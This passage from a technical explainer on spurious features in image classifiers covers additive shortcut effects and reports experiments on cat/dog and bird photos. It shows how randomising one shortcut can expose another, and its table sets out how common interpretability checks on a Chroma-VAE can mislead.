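The two features together decide the outcome, but editing either one alone does not change the prediction, because the other feature and the core feature still outweigh the edited one. Someone who looks only at the prediction after each edit may therefore conclude that the classifier depends on neither feature. The dependence is visible in the score, which falls from 2.6 to 1.0 after either edit.

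The same thing happened in a real network that Alavi trained to tell cats from dogs. The photos had eight added spurious features, such as coloured corners, tints and stripes, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network got every image wrong when all eight disagreed with the label, yet randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of its predictions. A test that counted changed predictions detected no spurious features in three of five training runs, while a test that measured the size of the change in score detected all eight in all five.

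The additive rule was also accurate for a network with four such features. The summed effects of reversing each feature alone explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across groups with several reversed features. These features were artificial and independent by design, so the rule may fit worse when, for example, a hospital's tag and its image style always occur together.

### Fixing one feature can expose another

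The rule also explains why removing a shortcut can make some results worse. Take a core feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time and three spurious features that agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their strengths are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. On an image where only the second spurious feature disagrees with the label, the margin is

1.39 + 2.94 − 1.99 + 0.41 = 2.75.

Training on images with the first spurious feature randomised removes that feature's term, leaving a margin of −0.19. The classifier now gets this image wrong because the first feature had been offsetting the second. Randomising the second feature as well leaves a margin of at least 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, so the classifier gets every combination right. The third feature doesn't need to be randomised because it is too weak to outweigh the core feature.

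Alavi found the same pattern in bird photos with both a background shortcut and a watermark shortcut:

| Randomised in training | Only the watermark disagrees | Only the background disagrees | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not affected by the rule | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not affected by the rule | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

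The two cells without a number are for images where only the randomised feature disagrees with the label. Those images can't lose support in this way. Randomising one feature lowered accuracy on images where only the other feature disagreed with the label, although worst-group accuracy rose each time. Someone who randomised the background and then tested only the watermark group would think the change had done harm.

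The effect was much larger when four features were not randomised. When Alavi randomised the other four of the eight features in the cat-and-dog photos, average accuracy on images where only some of the non-randomised features disagreed fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Discarding z1 in a Chroma-VAE could have a similar effect if z2 holds a second shortcut.

### How each check goes wrong

Saliency maps have a weakness when there are several spurious features, because different images may contain different ones. An average over the whole dataset can hide a pattern that occurs in only some images, so Achara and colleagues group images with similar maps.

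The table lists the most likely misreading by each check and a second check that can expose it.

| Check | Part of the feature is in z2 | z1 also holds core features | z2 holds a small copy | There are several spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reconstruction | The feature survives when noise replaces z1, so z1 seems not to hold it | Samples that keep z1 resemble the whole original, so z1 seems to hold only useful information | Samples that keep z2 look free of the feature | z2 looks clean because nobody looks for the second feature |
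| Latent resampling | Replacing z1 changes the output too little | Replacing z1 changes the output partly because core features go too | Replacing z1 leaves the copy in place, and standard normal noise in z2 exaggerates its effect | Replacing one feature changes few predictions |
| Saliency map | The map for z1 covers only part of the feature | The map for z1 highlights both the tag and the lung, but not which one the head uses | The feature looks dark beside stronger responses in z2 | An average map hides features that occur in few images |
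| Editing the input | Changing part of a background leaves the rest for the classifier to use | The edit measures dependence correctly but doesn't reveal that z2 lacks core features | The edit has no effect with nearest neighbours but a large one with another classifier on the same code | A single edit changes no predictions because the other features outvote it |
| **Second check** | Probe z2 for the feature, then resample z1 and the relevant part of z2 together | Compare classifiers on z1 and z2 among images with the same value of the spurious feature | Rescale the coordinates of z2, fit a logistic regression, and edit the feature in the input | Measure the change in score, and edit several features at once |
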